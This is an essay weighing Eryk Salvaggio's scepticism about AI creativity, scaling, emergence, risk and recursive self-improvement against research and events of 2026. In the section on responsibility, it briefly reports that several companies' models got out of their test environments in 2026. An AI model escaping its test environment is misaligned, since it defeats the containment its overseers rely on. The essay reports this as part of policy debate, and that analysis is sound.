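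Salvaggio had noticed something similar in pictures when he asked an image generator for people kissing for his 2023 essay *How to Read an AI Image*. He recalls in Cybernetic Forests that he always got heterosexual couples with similar skin tones. He suggests reading such a picture as an infographic, a prediction, based on the training data, of what an image with that description would look like.

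These findings show what models tend to produce when someone makes a short request and accepts the answer. They don't show how much more varied people's answers would be, and if 1,250 people were asked for a metaphor about time, many would surely choose a river. They also don't establish a limit on what a model can produce when a problem requires something new.

Two mathematical results from late 2026 put that limit much higher than the essay suggests. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles such as colouring the points of a network, where each link has a rule by which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. Some puzzles have a colouring that obeys almost every rule, while in others every colouring breaks almost all of them. According to the conjecture, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means that no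 fast general method exists unless most experts are wrong about the limits of computing. It follows that for many practical problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is also NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

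On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving the points of a space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every such operator on Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions, maps some smaller part of the space into itself, much as a spinning globe leaves its axis in place. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

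These results refute the idea that models can only recombine their training data in trivial ways. If the new constructions are recombinations of known techniques, so are most human proofs. "Accidental collisions" also poorly describes an argument in which every step has to follow from the ones before. Salvaggio used that phrase about diffusion models, and neither result came from one, so they don't refute his narrower claim. Mathematics also has an advantage over art because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether time is better described as a river.

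Whether the proofs were creative depends on the definition of creativity. If creative work has to be new and valuable, they qualify. If it has to come from somebody with something to express, the proofs don't settle the question, and Salvaggio could add that people chose the problems, which he considers a creative decision. He is entitled to use the second definition, but anyone who does can't cite the river metaphors as evidence against the machine. If creativity lies in the process, neither a dull metaphor nor a brilliant theorem shows whether the machine is creative.

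## Futurist myths: scaling, emergence and AI risk

Salvaggio's last two myths, scaling and emergence, concern what AI will become. On Pondering AI, he recalled workshops on biased systems where people would say that AI would soon be good enough to solve the problem. At first they said it as a joke, but after a while they said it seriously.

People can use this assumption of inevitable progress to excuse almost any delay. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), Salvaggio calls one version "generality debt". His example is experts who support using more energy now in the hope that AGI will explain how to solve the climate crisis. Even rapid progress wouldn't undo the harm done in the meantime. If a bank's software unfairly turns down a loan applicant this year, she still misses out on that loan even if next year's model is fairer.

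### Scaling

The belief in scale began with a real finding. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how well language models of different sizes predicted the next fragment of text. The error fell along a smooth curve as the models, the training data and the computing power grew. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by roughly a tenth. This let engineers estimate how well a larger model would predict text before training it.

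Some people went further and concluded that quantity would make up for poor quality. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) quote the researchers behind a Google dataset of captioned images, who thought they could avoid "heavy work on data curation and annotation" if the dataset was big enough. To test the idea, Birhane and colleagues compared two public datasets of images and captions from the web, one with about 400 million pairs and the other with 2.32 billion. They ran hate-speech detection software on samples of 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger.

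Hateful content was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset. On a broader measure, which also counted aggressive captions and attacks on particular targets, the rate rose by about 15%, from 0.298% to 0.344%. If the samples were representative, the number of such captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

These rates are low, and the software is crude. It scored one caption as probably aggressive because the writer begged somebody to tell a man to burn his trousers. Looser filtering of the larger dataset may also explain part of the rise. Still, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found a higher rate of bad captions in the larger dataset at every cut-off the researchers used.

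Birhane and colleagues also compared models of the same design, trained on one dataset or the other, by asking them to match photographs of faces with labels. With the larger dataset, the tendency to choose "human being" over seven offensive labels fell by half, and the tendency to label Black men's faces "criminal" rose fivefold. Salvaggio is therefore right that scraping more from the same sources won't remove bias. A larger dataset needn't be worse, though, since a company could vet what it adds. Outsiders could do this audit only because the data were public, which supports his warning that huge private datasets will be hard to regulate.

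In 2024 he also called the idea that scaling would lead to AGI "highly speculative". His 2025 essay cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He adds that people don't agree on what AGI is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defined it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

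On Pondering AI, Salvaggio went further and said that improvement from adding data was stalling. Anyone who took this as a forecast for AI in general was badly wrong, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show. But he had also noticed companies' shift to reasoning models, which proved very important.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, partly supports both halves of that remark. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws, now gives more credit to methods than to size. That supports Salvaggio's doubts about scale, but it also means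 that AI can keep advancing quickly even if scaling slows.

It also complicates Salvaggio's political argument. He says companies use the scaling myth to resist data protection, often by pointing to China, and to justify data centres that consume energy, land and water. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company can ask for more data centres without promising anything from bigger models. Salvaggio's argument about data rights is less affected, because Kaplan's statement is about computing power and doesn't settle how much data companies need.

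### Emergence

Engineers who know how well a model will predict text still don't know what it will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition, one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the full GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and three times as many parameters.

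Salvaggio thought the most rational explanation was that emergence comes from how researchers measure it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has ten tokens (fragments of text), and a model scores a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of scoring is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

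| Accuracy on each token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump on the test. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the improvement became much smoother.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets no credit for the probability it gives the right option unless that option ranks first. When they scored the probabilities that one family of models gave to the options, the jumps disappeared on these tests too.

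This explains the jump, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right, so a model with 0.99 accuracy per token is useful to them and one with 0.7 isn't, even if accuracy improves smoothly between the two. A smooth curve also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Wei and colleagues saw the prediction error improve while test scores stayed flat, but couldn't tell from it when the scores would rise.

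Salvaggio also raises the possibility that some models had already seen the answers in datasets too large for anyone to know their contents. This is a more serious challenge because it would mean the models had memorised the answers rather than gained the ability. It may well be true of some tests, and outsiders can't check without the training data. Memorisation can't explain new proofs, since nobody had written them down. But the new proofs probably owe a good deal to later training designed to improve the models' mathematics, and Salvaggio defined the emergence myth as the belief that models gain abilities "through pure exposure to data". His scepticism has held up quite well on that narrow definition.

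### What there is to fear

In his 2024 essay, Salvaggio says the practical danger is that people build complex systems around machines they wrongly believe to have discernment and logic, not that machines become extremely capable thinkers.

The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, may be an example. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes the use of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale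 Imagery* (September 2026).

If the reports are right, the case supports Salvaggio, because trusting the machine too much and acting too fast were enough to cause a disaster. But outdated intelligence can lead to a strike on a school even when no AI is involved. In *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Salvaggio quotes Kevin Baker, who objects to the phrase "AI error" because it makes the killing sound like something a better algorithm could have prevented. Baker's objection also applies, to some extent, to the essay's account, because "they trusted the machine too much" still centres on the machine, although people chose the war and the pace of the strikes.

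The essay also claims that doomsday fears encourage limits on competition "in the name of 'AI safety'". The AI researcher Kristian Kersting told Fortune (2025) that companies present the technology as so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everybody else dependent on them. The AI Now Institute argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. Salvaggio's later *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) is more charitable. It describes people in the AI risk community as well-meaning experts, not cynics and frauds, but argues that their language makes brittle systems seem more robust than they are.

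In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is hard to explain as marketing, since such pacing could slow down the signers' own employers. But even a sincere proposal could still lead to regulation that protects the largest companies from new rivals, depending on how lawmakers wrote it.

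People who worry about safety can also reply more directly to the essay that a system can be dangerous without understanding anything. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding the methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have an interest in impressing people, but Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

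Salvaggio asked in 2024 whether it was more likely that a compression algorithm would suddenly understand the world or that people would mistakenly think it did. The question leaves out systems that are very good at a dangerous task, whether or not they understand the world. For example, someone could use such a system to exploit a weakness in encryption as long as its method worked.

### Responsibility for what a model does

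Salvaggio now accepts much of this. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026), he writes that a machine whose text opens applications or runs code has acted in the world, whether or not it has any intent. He borrows two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to object to how people explain such actions.

Someone who takes the *intentional stance* predicts what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which is usually much quicker than taking the *design stance* and predicting it from what its makers designed it to do. For example, a person playing chess against a computer can assume that the computer wants to protect its queen, instead of working out its next move from how the program evaluates positions.

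Salvaggio asks both what a model is "trying" to do and how it was designed, and he often finds the first question helpful. By "radical intentionalism" he means insisting that only the first question is worth asking. He thinks this produces a "system from nowhere", his phrase in *The System From Nowhere* (2026) for AI described as if nobody had made it. Such descriptions leave out the company, its workers and its data centres, and blame the model for decisions that people made.

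In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) also blamed companies' procedures after several companies' models got out of their test environments in 2026. But they think making models do what people intend is an unsolved technical problem, and they want the law to cover development as well as released products. Someone can therefore hold a company responsible and still worry about what its models will do.

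Salvaggio's evidence that radical intentionalism dominates the industry is fairly thin. His main example is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who spoke of models as if they were independent actors. Yet Coxon also pointed to companies' own decisions when he warned that competition was leading them to abandon safety protocols.

Salvaggio also attacks the slogan that AI systems are "grown, not built", which he regards as an excuse for refusing to design them. He had already conceded some of the slogan's factual content in *The Black Box Myth* (2025), where he accepts that engineers can't trace exactly how training produces particular associations or edit them precisely. He separates this from things companies know but don't disclose, such as training data, hidden instructions to the model and changes to users' prompts. The design stance will therefore predict less about a language model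 than about a chess program. But a company doesn't need to predict every output to be responsible for selling the product. Salvaggio's comparison is the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and led to changes in how companies build cars.

### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". People now call this process recursive self-improvement. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 17 November 2026, Salvaggio disputes that it is close.

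Salvaggio's argument depends on a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Engineers give a model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and software marks each one right or wrong. The engineers then adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers, and repeat this with more problems. Salvaggio credits this method with much of models' recent improvement in mathematics and coding. He doesn't think the improvement will carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement requires, such as choosing a research question or noticing that an idea has failed.

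He cites Chen (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which says that anyone who builds a self-improvement loop assumes some automatic signal can replace human judgement. Without a good signal, he expects a closed loop to amplify its own output, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model will keep returning to similar ideas, much as chatbots kept comparing time to a river.

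METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best evidence on the other side. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Salvaggio objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and that the measures favour tasks with checkable answers. He also points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions are a serious limitation and a good example of the secrecy he complained about in *The Black Box Myth*.

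He prefers *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The agents were poor at using feedback and recognising when to start again. Two questions are a small sample, but these are the weaknesses I would expect from Salvaggio's argument.

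Both findings can be true. If engineering takes four-fifths of a research project and agents make that part ten times as fast, the whole project takes 28% of the original time. Even if engineering took no time, the project would be only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining fifth. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff. Salvaggio argues mainly against a loop with no people in it, whereas METR measured one that still includes them.

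Three days after Salvaggio's essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so this is the kind of task on which Salvaggio expects models to do well. Alpöge also guided the approach until near the end, when Claude was far ahead of him, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But a proof checker can only confirm steps that are already written out. Choosing which half-formed idea is worth weeks of work takes judgement, and at least some of that judgement probably came from Claude. Checkable and open-ended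 work are therefore harder to separate than Salvaggio's argument requires.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They are less sceptical than Salvaggio about where AI is going. They call it transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will end in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Salvaggio could agree with most of this, but he would have to give up his 2024 claim that extremely capable machines are not among the practical risks.
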